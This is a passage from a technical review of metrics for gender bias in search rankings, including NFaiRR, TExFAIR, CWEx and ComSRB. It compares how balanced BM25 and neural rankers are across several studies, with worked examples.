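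$$\text{SetFaiRR}(S)=\bar{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{t}p(i)$$

Dividing by IFaiRR puts it on the same scale as NFaiRR. In the example, the average neutrality is 0.5 and the position weights add up to 2.131, so the expected total is 1.065. After normalisation the baseline is 0.810. Working through all six possible orders of the three documents gives the same average. The ranker's 0.670 is lower, because it put the least neutral document first. (The last line of the published derivation has an extra factor of $t$, which would make the baseline 2.43. The lines before it lead to the formula given here.)

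The same reasoning applies to ARaB, whose position weights add up to 1. A random order of the three documents has an expected Boolean ARaB of +0.333, compared with +0.611 for the ranker's order. The documents themselves therefore account for 0.333 of the male skew, and the ranker's order adds the other 0.278.

Rekabsaz and colleagues calculate the baseline for two sets of passages. The first is the whole MS MARCO collection, which shows how gendered its passages are in general. The second is BM25's top 200 passages for the query, which their neural models re-rank. The second set is the closer comparison for a re-ranker, but it depends on BM25's ranking.

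A score below the baseline is also weaker evidence against a ranker because a ranker can score that low without preferring gendered words. A random order ignores relevance, and many of the 200 passages will have little to do with the question. If the passages that answer a question about careers tend to describe actual people, with pronouns, then any ranker that finds them will score below a shuffled list. To look into this, Rekabsaz and colleagues also measured lists in which they moved the passages marked as relevant to the top. These lists give some idea of how balanced a very accurate ranking would be, within the limits of the marking.

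### Balance across the whole list

NFaiRR scores each document separately, so a male result and a female result cannot offset each other. Abolghasemi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two lists for the query "who is the best football player". One mixes all-male and all-female documents, and the other is much more one-sided. Every document in both lists has a neutrality of 0, so both lists get an NFaiRR of 0, the worst possible score, although Abolghasemi and colleagues consider the mixed list clearly fairer.

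NFaiRR can't distinguish a list that mixes male-skewed and female-skewed pages from an all-male one. This is defensible, because two one-sided pages don't make a neutral page, and someone who opens only the first result sees one gender whatever comes below it. But someone who scans all ten results would see a difference that the score misses. Whether NFaiRR's approach is better therefore depends on whether people read the list or pick one item from it.

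Abolghasemi and colleagues based their alternative, TExFAIR, on an existing framework called attention-weighted rank fairness. The framework adds up the attention that a list gives to each group, converts the totals into shares, and compares those with target shares. TExFAIR applies this to individual words. The attention given to male words in a list is:

$$A_m=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{n_m(d_i)}{|d_i|}\,p(i)$$

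where $n_m(d_i)$ is the number of male words in the document at rank $i$, $|d_i|$ is the document's length in words, and $p(i)$ is the same position weight as before. $A_f$ is the corresponding total for female words. The male share is $s_m=A_m/(A_m+A_f)$, the female share $s_f$ is the remainder, and the target for each is one half.

In the example, the first result adds 2/50 × 1 = 0.04 to the male total. The third adds 1/50 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the male total and 3/50 × 0.5 = 0.03 to the female total. The totals are 0.05 and 0.03, so the male share is 0.625 and the female share is 0.375. Each share differs from one half by 0.125, and these differences add up to a divergence of 0.25.

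So far the second result has played no part, because it has no gendered words. That would be a serious flaw in a list where most results are neutral. If nine results had no gendered words and the tenth said "he" once, the male share would be 100% and the list would get the worst possible score. TExFAIR therefore multiplies the divergence by a discount $D$, which is the share of the position weights that belongs to documents with at least one gendered word:

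$$D=\frac{\sum_{i\,:\,n_m(d_i)+n_f(d_i)>0}p(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}p(i)},\qquad \text{TExFAIR}=1-D\left(\left|s_m-\tfrac12\right|+\left|s_f-\tfrac12\right|\right)$$

The first and third results of the example hold 1.5 of the total weight of 2.131, so $D$ is 0.704. The divergence falls from 0.25 to 0.176, which makes TExFAIR 0.824. In the list with nine neutral results and a single "he" at the bottom, the score rises from 0 to 0.94. Abolghasemi and colleagues found that without the discount, scores depended heavily on the cut-off, because each added result could bring in a few gendered words that completely changed the shares. With the discount, TExFAIR was much steadier, as was NFaiRR.

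The researchers who developed TExFAIR considered a simpler remedy: give each document one unit of attention and divide it between the genders according to the document's words, or equally if it has no gendered words. They rejected this because it ignores how often the words occur. Suppose a 50-word passage at rank 1 mentions one woman's name, and another at rank 2 has ten male words. The simpler method would give female words 61% of the attention because the passage containing the woman's name ranks higher, whereas TExFAIR would give them 14%.

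Dividing by length also gives the same word more weight in a shorter passage. If the third passage in the example were 25 words long instead of 50, its gendered words would count double, both totals would be 0.06, and the list would get a perfect score of 1. This weighting makes sense if readers spend equal time on each passage, but a search engine that displays fixed-length snippets would need a different calculation.

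### Choosing how much neutrality is worth

All of these measures count words, with the errors that come from doing so. Mousavian and colleagues designed CWEx to use one label per document instead, male, female or neutral, which a person or a language model can supply. The exposure of each label is its share of the position weights:

$$X_g=\frac{\sum_{i\,:\,\text{label}(d_i)=g}p(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}p(i)}$$

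$$\text{CWEx}=\alpha X_{\text{neutral}}-(1-\alpha)\left|X_{\text{male}}-X_{\text{female}}\right|$$

The researcher chooses $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to set how much neutral documents count compared with the gap between the genders. The score ranges from $\alpha-1$, for a list entirely about one gender, to $\alpha$, for an entirely neutral list.

If the labels in the example are male, neutral and female, the exposures are 0.469 for male, 0.296 for neutral and 0.235 for female. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, CWEx is 0.5 × 0.296 − 0.5 × 0.235 = 0.031. It is −0.128 with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 0.137 with $\alpha$ at 0.7. These three scores can't be compared because the range of CWEx shifts with $\alpha$.

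The three exposures add up to 1, so when $\alpha$ is 0.5 the formula reduces to 0.5 minus the exposure of whichever gender has more. In the example that is 0.5 − 0.469 = 0.031, as before. The split of the remaining exposure between neutral documents and the other gender doesn't affect the score, so relabelling the third document as neutral would leave it unchanged. With a lower $\alpha$, adding a document about a woman to a list that leans male raises the score more than adding a neutral one at the same rank, and a higher $\alpha$ reverses this.

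Mousavian and colleagues suggest weighting balance more heavily for topics such as social roles and professional development, and neutrality for scientific and regulatory topics. They tested weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. On 20 queries from the set of 1,765, the MiniLM re-ranker was the fairest of four rankers at the two lower weights, and a BERT re-ranker was the fairest at the highest. A third re-ranker, TinyBERT, was the fairest by NFaiRR. The margins were small (at 0.7, BERT led MiniLM by about 0.001), and 20 queries are too few to rank systems this close together. Still, a researcher could have put any of the three first by choosing a measure that favored it.

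The same results contain an example of cancellation. Mousavian and colleagues separately report the gap between male and female exposure, which is only 0.009 for BERT on those 20 queries. But BERT's CWEx scores, −0.0924 with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 0.3371 with $\alpha$ at 0.7, imply that the average gap inside CWEx is 0.264, and the score for 0.5 confirms this. The 0.009 figure is smaller probably because it compares male and female exposure after averaging each over all the queries, so male-leaning lists offset female-leaning ones. BERT has the smallest gap of the four rankers by that measure, but MiniLM has the smallest average gap within each query, at 0.246.

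### More than two genders

RaB and ARaB subtract the score for one gender's words from the score for the other's, so they cannot include a third gender. Researchers can extend the other measures to include one, some more easily than others.

Rekabsaz and colleagues define neutrality for any number of groups, each with a target share, as 1 minus the sum of the distances between the actual and target shares. With two groups and equal targets, the distances add up to at most 1, so neutrality stays between 0 and 1, as they intended. With three groups and equal targets, a document that mentions only one group has distances of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives a neutrality of −1/3. Anyone using the measure with three genders would have to rescale it first. TExFAIR avoids this problem because its general form subtracts the divergence from the divergence's largest possible value instead of from 1. For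 CWEx, Mousavian and colleagues propose replacing the gap between male and female with the gap between the most and least exposed groups. All three measures would still need word lists or labels that recognise the added group, and very few of these exist.

### How often the measures disagree

Four invented lists, each with ten 50-word results, show how much the measures can differ. NFaiRR uses a threshold of 1 and the whole collection as background, and CWEx uses an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and labels based on the words.

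| Ten results | Boolean ARaB | NFaiRR | TExFAIR | CWEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "He" once in every result | +1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| "He" twice and "she" twice in alternate results, starting with "he" | +0.18 | 0 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Five results with no gendered words, then five with "he" twice | +0.18 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The second list mentions a man in every result, and NFaiRR gives it a perfect score because one "he" per result is within the threshold. TExFAIR has no threshold and gives it the worst score. (Klasnja and colleagues print the condition as fewer than $\tau$ gendered words instead of at most $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 1, that would lower the list's NFaiRR from 1 to 0.) The term-frequency ARaB, as printed, would be 0 because "he" occurs only once in each result.

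The last two lists have almost the same ARaB. The list with five neutral results is fairer by NFaiRR and CWEx, whereas the one that alternates between men and women is fairer by TExFAIR. Both results are reasonable because they follow from different ideas of a fair list, one with as little gendered content as possible and one that shows both genders equally.

Real result lists are less extreme, but the two measures still disagree substantially. Abolghasemi and colleagues calculated the correlation between NFaiRR and TExFAIR across individual queries for 11 rankers and two sets of queries. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.55, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that one measure accounts for 12% to 31% of the variation in the other. Agreement was generally lower on the 215 fairness-sensitive queries than on the larger set.

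The two measures agree more closely on rankers than on individual queries. On both query sets, NFaiRR and TExFAIR rank the same three bi-encoders in the top three, though not always in the same order, and rank BM25 last. Averaging over hundreds of queries apparently removes much of the disagreement, so the choice between the two measures matters less for comparing rankers on a large set of queries than for making a claim about a particular search.

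Klasnja and colleagues compared NFaiRR with both versions of ARaB on BM25's top 10 results for the 1,765 non-gendered queries. They sorted the queries from most to least biased by each measure, divided each ranking into quarters, and counted how many queries each pair of measures put in the same quarter. The measures agreed fairly well about the most and least biased queries. In the middle two quarters, NFaiRR and ARaB had only about half of their queries in common. Chance would produce 25%, but two studies using different measures could still easily reach different conclusions about whether an ordinary query is a problem. Klasnja and colleagues conclude that a method for reducing bias may appear to work by one measure and not by another, so reporting only some of the measures is incomplete.

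They also tested how much the scores depend on the word lists by using a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words. With shorter lists, the scores bunched together, which made it harder to tell more biased queries from less biased ones. This happened more with ARaB, while NFaiRR was more sensitive to which words were used. Scores from studies with different word lists are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

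Klasnja and colleagues also used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, to see which features of the top 10 results correlated with each measure. References to men had the strongest correlation with all three. References to women came second for both versions of ARaB but weren't among the top five for NFaiRR. They infer that NFaiRR leans toward the male gender and may itself be biased. But the formula treats the genders identically, so exchanging them leaves every score unchanged. A simpler explanation is that male words vary more in these results and so account for more of the variation in the score, which would make the finding a result of the documents and word lists rather than the formula.

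*Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) reports that most recent studies still use NFaiRR, and repeats the objection to scoring documents one at a time.

### Measuring stereotypes without pronouns

A list of results can repeat a stereotype without containing any words from the gender lists. Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure for such cases in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, based on whether queries on stereotypically female subjects return documents with stereotypically female language, and likewise for male subjects and language.

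They begin with word vectors and the gender direction that earlier research found among them. The gender score of a word $w$ is the cosine of the angle between its vector and that direction, $w_g$:

$$g(w)=\frac{w\cdot w_g}{|w|\,|w_g|}$$

Positive scores are female and negative ones male. "Sister" scores 0.31 and "brother" −0.22. Words with no gender by definition also get scores, so "hygienist" scores as female and "electrician" as male. Fabris and colleagues combine the word scores into a score for each query and a score for its result list. They then plot the list scores against the query scores for many queries. Their measure, gender stereotype reinforcement (GSR), is the slope of the line through the points.

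Suppose a query about nursing scores 0.10 and its results score 0.06, while a query about electrical work scores −0.10 and its results score −0.06. The results differ by 0.12 and the queries by 0.20, so the slope is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. A slope of 0 would mean that the language of the results is unrelated to the stereotype in the query.

GSR measures a different property from the lean that RaB measures. If every list shifted toward male language by 0.05, the results in the example would score 0.01 and −0.11, but they would still differ by 0.12 and the slope would still be 0.6. GSR therefore can't detect a search engine that favors men equally on every subject. An engine that returned female results for nursing and male results for electrical work could have an average RaB of 0 and a high GSR.

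However, a positive slope doesn't prove that a ranker is biased. Results about nursing will contain "nursing" and related words, and if those words have female scores, the results will too. Fabris and colleagues accept that some grouping of this kind is inevitable because each subject has its own vocabulary. They used the measure mainly to compare rankers with one another on Robust04, a collection of news articles. The rankers included BM25, methods that average word vectors, and two early neural models, all older than the BERT-based systems used in most later research. They also checked that the measure was stable when they changed the text and the method behind the word vectors. This check matters because the measure uses one model's gender associations to assess another's.

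### Comparing lists instead of counting words

Ratz and colleagues run a non-gendered query, then male and female versions of it, and check which of these two sets of results the original results resemble more. This measure, which they call comparative search result bias (ComSRB), does not require judging the documents' gender.

In a simplified example, a query about negotiating a salary returns documents A, B, C and D. Adding "for men" returns A, B, C and E, and adding "for women" returns A, F, G and H. The original list shares three documents with the "for men" list and one with the "for women" list, so it leans male. This method doesn't require anyone to decide what makes a document male, and it would work even if none of the documents contained a pronoun.

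Ratz and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO with bi-encoders and cross-encoders. They report that measures based on gendered words were highly sensitive to wording and that ComSRB reduced the problem. But Ratz (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, found that counting gendered words worked well only in some subject areas and that comparing lists was more vulnerable to irrelevant results. If the female version of a query brings up irrelevant pages, the original list will look male simply because it contains better answers.

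The comparison also assumes that "for men" and "for women" are equivalent additions to a query. Websites may well publish more advice addressed specifically to women and leave advice for men unmarked. The male query would then return general pages, as the original query does, and the result would count as a male lean. This could be evidence that writers of general advice treat men as the default reader, or it could be an artefact of how people write titles. ComSRB alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

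Measuring how much two lists resemble each other requires a formula of its own. García-Sardiña and colleagues use rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare the jobs that a system returns for the masculine and feminine forms of a title:

$$\text{RBO}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|M_j\cap F_j|}{j}$$

$M_j$ and $F_j$ are the top $j$ jobs for the masculine and the feminine query, the numerator counts the jobs they share, and $k$ is the depth of the comparison. If the masculine query returns jobs A, B, C and the feminine query returns B, A, C, the overlap is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at depths 2 and 3, so RBO is 0.667. García-Sardiña and colleagues average RBO over all titles. A score near 1 means that the gender of the query hardly affects the results. Unlike ComSRB, the score has no direction, so it doesn't show which form gets the better jobs.

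They describe a score of 0 as total dissimilarity, but their scores can't fall that low. They compare rankings of every job in the collection, so both lists contain the same items and overlap completely by the end. For long lists, two unrelated orderings would score about 0.5 on average, and an exactly reversed one would score about 0.31. A score of 0.9 therefore means a larger effect of gender than it would if scores could range from 0 to 1. Abolghasemi and colleagues used a version of RBO that concentrates on the top 10, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

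Ratz also checked whether list comparison agrees with two other kinds of test. One measures how a model ranks a fixed selection of documents, and the other checks for gender in the query's vector, before any search. The vector test correlated moderately and positively with list comparison across three models. The fixed-document test correlated strongly and positively with it across five models taken together, but the correlation was negative or absent for two of the five individually. When Ratz trained models further on biased data about users' behavior, 10 of 13 measurements went up, but only the fixed-document test showed a statistically significant effect.

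## Do neural rankers return more male-leaning results than keyword search?

Some neural rankers do, slightly, but neural rankers usually return fewer gendered results of either kind. In 2020 Rekabsaz and Schedl found that BERT rankers leaned further toward men than BM25 did. Later studies that measured gender balance, regardless of which gender the results favored, have mostly found neural rankers more balanced. Both findings can be true because a ranker can cut results about men but cut results about women even more. Most of the evidence comes from queries that researchers picked for their skewed results. On two query sets built in other ways, BM25 does about as well as the neural rankers.

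### A slightly larger male lean

Rekabsaz and Schedl ran their 1,765 non-gendered queries through BM25 and six neural re-rankers. Four of the re-rankers (KNRM, MatchPyramid, PACRR and ConvKNRM) use an older design that gives each word one fixed vector and looks for patterns of similarity between query words and passage words. The other two were cross-encoders built on BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large. All six re-ordered passages that BM25 had retrieved, and the BERT models worked on its top 200.

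All seven rankers leaned male. With a cut-off of 10, BM25 had a Boolean RaB of 0.039 and BERT-Base had 0.056. This means that results with only male words outnumbered results with only female words by an average of 0.39 per list of ten for BM25 and 0.56 for BERT-Base. The difference is 0.17 results per list, or about one result in every six searches. Few users would notice this, but it could add up over millions of searches.

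Rekabsaz and Schedl compared the neural models with BM25 on four versions of the measure at four cut-offs, for a total of 96 comparisons. In their printed results, the neural model leans further toward men in 89 comparisons, ties in two and leans less in five (they count four exceptions). This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all 96 comparisons use the same queries and the cut-offs overlap. A few extra male passages near the top of BERT's lists by chance would have raised its score at every cut-off.

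They write that neural models "significantly intensify gender bias" but report no significance tests. A rough calculation suggests which gaps might not be due to chance. Suppose the Boolean scores of individual queries have a standard deviation of 0.35 and two rankers' scores for the same query have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the two rankers' averages is then 0.35/√1765, or about 0.008. BERT-Base's gap of 0.017 would be about twice the standard error, which is borderline significant. KNRM's gap of 0.002 would be far too small to distinguish from chance.

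Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, measured BM25 and the four older neural models again on the same 1,765 queries. They also tested their own ranker, built on Backpack, a pretrained language model that represents each word as a mixture of several fixed vectors. They designed the ranker so that they could turn down its gender associations, but the fair comparison here is the version they measured with those associations unchanged.

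The table gives the Boolean RaB from both studies.

| Ranker | Top 5, 2020 | Top 10, 2020 | Top 30, 2020 | Top 10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| KNRM | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| PACRR | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| BERT-Base | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.055 | – |
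| BERT-Large | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.052 | – |
| Backpack, unadjusted | – | – | – | 0.047 |

The older neural models again returned more male-leaning results than BM25, as they had in the 2020 study. But the unadjusted Backpack ranker's results were about as male-leaning as BM25's. The two never differed by more than 0.003 across four cut-offs and four versions of the measure, even though the Backpack ranker was much better at finding relevant passages (an MRR of 0.334 against 0.194). Using a pretrained language model therefore doesn't always make results more male-leaning. Afzali and colleagues did not include a BERT ranker, so their study doesn't show whether BERT's larger lean would appear again.

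The scores for the same rankers also changed between the two studies. BM25 rose from 0.039 to 0.048, and PACRR and ConvKNRM each rose by 0.019, more than the gap between BM25 and BERT-Base in 2020. Afzali and colleagues used different settings for BM25's two constants, and it is unclear whether they used the same word lists, since they print only three words per gender. Whatever the cause, researchers' routine choices can change a score about as much as replacing BM25 with BERT did.

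(The formula in the 2025 paper subtracts male words from female ones, which would turn all these scores into female leans. This is almost certainly a slip. Klasnja and colleagues print the same reversed formula and then describe positive scores as male.)

### Better balance

A year after the first study, Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced NFaiRR and applied it to the 215 fairness-sensitive queries. BM25 scored 0.786, where 1 is the best possible score. All six neural models scored higher, from 0.813 for MatchPyramid to 0.854 for a four-layer version of BERT, and each improvement was statistically significant. The BERT models in this study were much smaller than the two whose results had leaned furthest toward men in 2020.

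On the 30 queries from the TREC Deep Learning track, the order was reversed. BM25 scored 0.984 and the two BERT models 0.967 and 0.974. Rekabsaz and colleagues mark statistical significance only for improvements over BM25, so it's unclear whether BM25's lead on so few queries is more than chance. All the scores are close to 1, so no ranker could do much better than the others.

Abolghasemi and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested BM25 against ten neural models on NFaiRR and TExFAIR, using both the 215 queries and the larger set from 2020. BM25 scored lower in all 40 comparisons, and 39 of the differences were significant after a correction for multiple testing. The exception was the TExFAIR score of the MiniLM cross-encoder on the larger set (0.752 against BM25's 0.748).

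Eight of the ten neural models were bi-encoders and cross-encoders. The other two, UniCOIL and DeepImpact, use a neural network to weight each word in a passage, but they score passages by matching words, as BM25 does. On the larger query set they had NFaiRR scores of 0.782 and 0.772, well above BM25's 0.723 and close to the cross-encoders' 0.770 to 0.780. A ranker can therefore return more balanced results than BM25 without comparing vectors for whole passages. The bi-encoders scored highest, at 0.788 to 0.799.

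Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute BM25's low score on the 215 queries to noisier results. BM25 will return a passage that shares words with a question about careers but is a story about one person, and such stories are full of pronouns. This could plausibly explain the gap between BM25 and the other rankers, but not the differences among the neural models. MiniLM was the most accurate ranker that Abolghasemi and colleagues tested, and on the larger query set it was the least balanced of the ten neural models on both measures.

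All of these scores rely on counting words, which misses many gendered passages. Mousavian and colleagues used human labels to compare BM25 with three cross-encoders on 20 queries from each of the two MS MARCO sets. They report CWEx for three weights, from which the share of exposure given to neutral passages can be calculated. On the queries from the larger set, neutral passages received 48% of the exposure with BM25 and 59% or 60% with the cross-encoders. On the fairness-sensitive queries, they received 76% with BM25 and 81% or 82% with the cross-encoders. BM25's lists were therefore also the most gendered on both sets when judged by people, although 20 queries is a small sample and the study reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

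The labels could also show the direction of the skew, but Mousavian and colleagues don't state which gender had more exposure. On the queries from the larger set, the overall gap was 0.009 for BERT and 0.035 for BM25. On the fairness-sensitive queries, it was 0.040 for BERT and 0.054 for BM25. BERT's lists were therefore no more lopsided on average than BM25's. This doesn't support the 2020 finding, but the sample is too small to be much evidence against it.

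### How large the differences are

These studies are easier to compare when their scores are converted into results per list of ten. The conversion treats an NFaiRR score of 0.8 as equivalent to two results about only one gender and eight neutral ones. A result that mentions both genders unequally counts as a fraction of a one-gender result.

| Study | Queries | What the figures count | BM25 | Neural ranker |
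|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekabsaz and Schedl | 1,765 | Male-only results minus female-only ones | 0.4 | 0.6 (BERT-Base) |
| Afzali and colleagues | 1,765 | Male-only results minus female-only ones | 0.5 | 0.5 (Backpack) |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | 1,765 | One-sided results | 2.8 | 2.2 (BERT) |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | 215 | One-sided results | 1.9 | 1.1 (BERT) |
| Rekabsaz and colleagues | 215 | One-sided results | 2.1 | 1.5 (BERT, four layers) |
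| Rekabsaz and colleagues | 30 from TREC | One-sided results | 0.2 | 0.3 (BERT, four layers) |
| Mousavian and colleagues | 20 of the 1,765 | Results that people labelled male or female | 5.2 | 4.1 (BERT) |
| Mousavian and colleagues | 20 of the 215 | Results that people labelled male or female | 2.4 | 1.8 (BERT) |

On the MS MARCO queries, replacing BM25 with a BERT ranker removes between half a one-sided result and slightly more than one from each list. It increases the male lean by at most about a fifth of a result. The gain in balance, which significance tests support, is therefore several times larger than the shift toward men.

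### How both results can be true

Suppose two rankers each return ten results for each of two queries. Ranker A returns six male-only results for the first query and six female-only results for the second. Ranker B returns two male-only results for the first and one for the second. All other results are neutral. A's Boolean RaB is +0.6 for the first query and −0.6 for the second, which average 0. B's scores are +0.2 and +0.1, which average +0.15, so B is the biased ranker by this signed measure. But any measure that rewards neutral documents will give B the better score, because only 3 of its 20 results are gendered, compared with 12 of A's.

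Real lists may differ in a similar way. The 2020 and 2024 studies used the same large set of queries, so their figures can be combined as an illustration. If BM25 returns 2.8 one-sided results per list and the male ones outnumber the female ones by 0.4, then about 1.6 are male and 1.2 are female. For BERT, 2.2 one-sided results with a male surplus of 0.6 gives about 1.4 male and 0.8 female. BERT would then return fewer results about men than BM25 but still lean further toward men, because the number about women would fall even more. The exact numbers are unreliable because the two studies used different BERT models and word lists, but the published scores don't rule out this pattern.

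Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that searches Wikipedia and then writes an answer. They asked questions that had both a man and a woman as correct answers, and measured how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman. It favored men on four of nine topics and women on the other five. These opposite skews nearly canceled, so the signed average over the topics was −0.0004, while the average size of the skew was 0.0175. The figures describe the system's answers, not its search results, but skews in search results can cancel in the same way.

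Cancellation is only a candidate explanation for the conflict between the studies of search results. Other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

One difference between the studies is the choice of models. BERT-Base and BERT-Large had the largest male lean in 2020, but neither of the later studies that favored BERT on balance used those trained models. The Backpack result shows that the lean can vary between pretrained models.

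Another is the word lists, since the studies that used NFaiRR added first names to the 2020 list. If BM25 returns more passages about named people than neural rankers do, the longer list lowers BM25's balance score without affecting the 2020 comparison. Klasnja and colleagues tested the effect of the lists only on BM25's results, so it isn't known whether the choice of list would change the order of the rankers.

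The background set is a less likely cause. For any one query, it divides every ranker's score by the same number, so it can't change the order of the rankers on that query. It also can't explain why BM25 scored higher on the 215 queries in the 2024 study (0.807) than in the 2021 study (0.786), because the 2024 study's larger background set could only have lowered the score. That difference more likely comes from BM25's settings, and it is about a third as large as the gap between BM25 and BERT in the 2021 study.

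The choice of queries doesn't explain the conflict, since Abolghasemi and colleagues found BM25 the least balanced on the same queries that Rekabsaz and Schedl had used. None of the five studies ran a direct test, which would be to score one set of result lists from BM25 and several neural rankers with both kinds of measure and a single word list.

### Why every ranker did worse than a shuffled list

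On the 215 queries, Rekabsaz and colleagues report a random-order baseline of 0.948 for BM25's top 200 passages, far above BM25's 0.786 and the best BERT model's 0.854. Much of this gap could come from how the queries were selected, and some from the fact that useful answers are more gendered than other passages, so the gap does not by itself show that rankers of every kind pull gendered passages to the top.

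The 215 queries come from the set that Rekabsaz and Schedl chose for skew in the top ten results. This selection makes the top ten look more skewed than the passages further down, even if the rankers have no gender bias.

An imaginary search engine that ranks passages at random shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 5% of the candidate passages for every query are about one gender only and the rest are neutral. The average top ten then has 0.5 one-sided results and a neutrality of 0.95, the same as the candidates as a whole. By chance, about 8.6% of queries will have at least two one-sided results in the top ten. If a researcher keeps only those queries, the average top ten contains 2.15 one-sided results and its neutrality drops to 0.785, while the neutrality of the full 200 candidates is still about 0.94. These scores are almost the same as the real ones, 0.786 and 0.948, even though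 the imaginary search engine ignores gender.

The close match is partly luck. Rekabsaz and Schedl pooled the lists of seven rankers instead of selecting on one, so the effect on BM25 alone should be weaker than in this example. They also selected for skew in one direction, not for the number of gendered results, and real passages about the same subject tend to resemble one another. Still, the example shows that selection alone can produce a gap of the size they found.

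The TREC queries, which were not chosen for skewed results, support this explanation. For those queries, a random order of the top 200 scores 0.987 and BM25 scores 0.984, so the gap almost disappears. Thirty queries are too few to be conclusive, but if rankers strongly favored gendered passages in general, some sign of it should appear here too.

The second reason is relevance. When Rekabsaz and colleagues moved the passages marked as relevant to the top of each list, they saw no clear pattern, but on the TREC queries all the rankers scored 0.964 or 0.965. Presumably TREC's judges marked enough relevant passages for each query to fill most of the top ten, whichever ranker supplied the rest. A list of relevant passages therefore scores about 0.965, lower than a random order. That would also explain why BM25 scored better than BERT on these queries, since the BERT models were better at finding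 relevant passages, and relevant passages were slightly more gendered.

The 215 MS MARCO queries usually have only one marked passage each, so moving it to first place changes little besides that position, which has 22% of the weight. BM25's score rose by 0.023, which implies that the marked passages have an average neutrality of roughly 0.786 + 0.023/0.22, or 0.89. The same calculation gives between 0.87 and 0.89 for the other rankers. It ignores cases in which the marked passage was already first, but the agreement between rankers suggests that it isn't far off. The passages that people marked as answers are therefore more gendered than a random selection from the top 200, which scores 0.948, but less gendered than the results of any ranker without debiasing.

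By this standard, the four-layer BERT model scores only about 0.03 lower than a very accurate ranker might, and BM25 scores about 0.1 lower.

### Whether selection also explains BM25's low scores

Query selection can explain why all the rankers scored below a shuffled list. It is harder to tell whether selection also explains why BM25 scored lowest, because BM25 and the six neural models each contributed the same number of lists when Rekabsaz and Schedl chose the queries.

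Later neural models may have had an advantage because their results were not used to select the queries. In the imaginary example, the first engine scored 0.785 on the selected queries, while a second engine with its own random order would score about 0.94, only because the researcher chose queries on which the first engine had been unlucky. Like the second engine, the five bi-encoders in the 2024 study had no part in the selection. They also search the whole collection instead of re-ordering BM25's candidates, so their lists have less in common with those of the seven original rankers. They had the best NFaiRR scores on the larger query set, as this explanation predicts.

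But the pattern isn't consistent. TK, a neural model that was also new in the 2021 study, scored 0.831, lower than the 0.842 of ConvKNRM, which had helped to select the queries. Six of the seven original rankers were also neural. If those six tend to make the same mistakes, the set should contain more queries on which neural rankers do badly, which would favor BM25.

Queries that researchers chose in another way give better evidence. On the TREC queries, BM25 was slightly ahead of BERT. Mousavian and colleagues also ran their four rankers on *Grep-BiasIR*, a test set whose makers wrote the queries by hand. Calculated from the CWEx scores as before, the share of exposure that went to neutral documents was 40% for BM25, BERT and TinyBERT, and 43% for MiniLM, so BM25's earlier disadvantage had disappeared. However, the test set has equal numbers of male, female and neutral documents, which limits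 how skewed any list can get.

BM25 is less balanced than neural rankers on queries with skewed results, but there is no good evidence that it is less balanced on ordinary queries. Testing both on a random sample of non-gendered queries would answer the question, and the sample could come from the large set of automatically labelled queries that Le and colleagues collected.

The same caution applies to the direction of the skew, because the average lean depends partly on how Rekabsaz and Schedl chose their queries. They took equal numbers of male-leaning and female-leaning queries from each ranker, which would hide any imbalance if ordinary searches returned strongly male lists much more often than strongly female ones. They then removed more male queries than female ones. The average over the remaining 1,765 queries can be used to compare rankers, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary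 BM25 or BERT search leans toward men.

### Newer models

The comparisons so far mostly involve BERT and models of similar size. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested GTE-base, a newer bi-encoder that is still about as large as BERT-Base. They wrote questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and used a language model to label the top result for each. On 145 test questions and a collection built from Wikipedia, the share of top results about men was 25 percentage points higher than the share about women. With so few questions, the standard error is about 8 points, so the lean toward men is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

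This lean is much larger than the 4 to 6 points Rekabsaz and Schedl found, but the questions are very different. Nearly every good answer to a question about a famous athlete is about a particular person, whereas most MS MARCO passages mention nobody's gender. Wikipedia also has more biographies of men than of women, so a ranker with no preference would probably lean male too. Kim and colleagues didn't test BM25, and they state that their measure can't separate the model's bias from the collection's. The same model scored 52 points toward men on their validation collection, which suggests that much of the result depends on the documents.

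Park and colleagues found the opposite lean in the search stage of their system, which combines the E5 bi-encoder with the BGE re-ranker. Each query named one man and one woman, both correct answers, and the researchers checked whether each person's Wikipedia article was among the five the re-ranker selected. On eight of the nine topics, the system found the woman's article more often than the man's. But retrieving a woman the query names is easier than retrieving one when it names nobody, so the result doesn't contradict the male lean of GTE-base. This study doesn't include BM25 either.

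A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues compares the scores that five bi-encoders give to single documents, not the balance of whole lists. None of these studies tests the rankers built on large language models that now lead the standard benchmarks, so it is still unknown whether those rankers return more male-leaning results than BM25. They were trained on far more text than BERT was, and their developers often train them further to avoid stereotypes, so neither BERT's male lean in 2020 nor its better balance in later studies reliably predicts how they behave.

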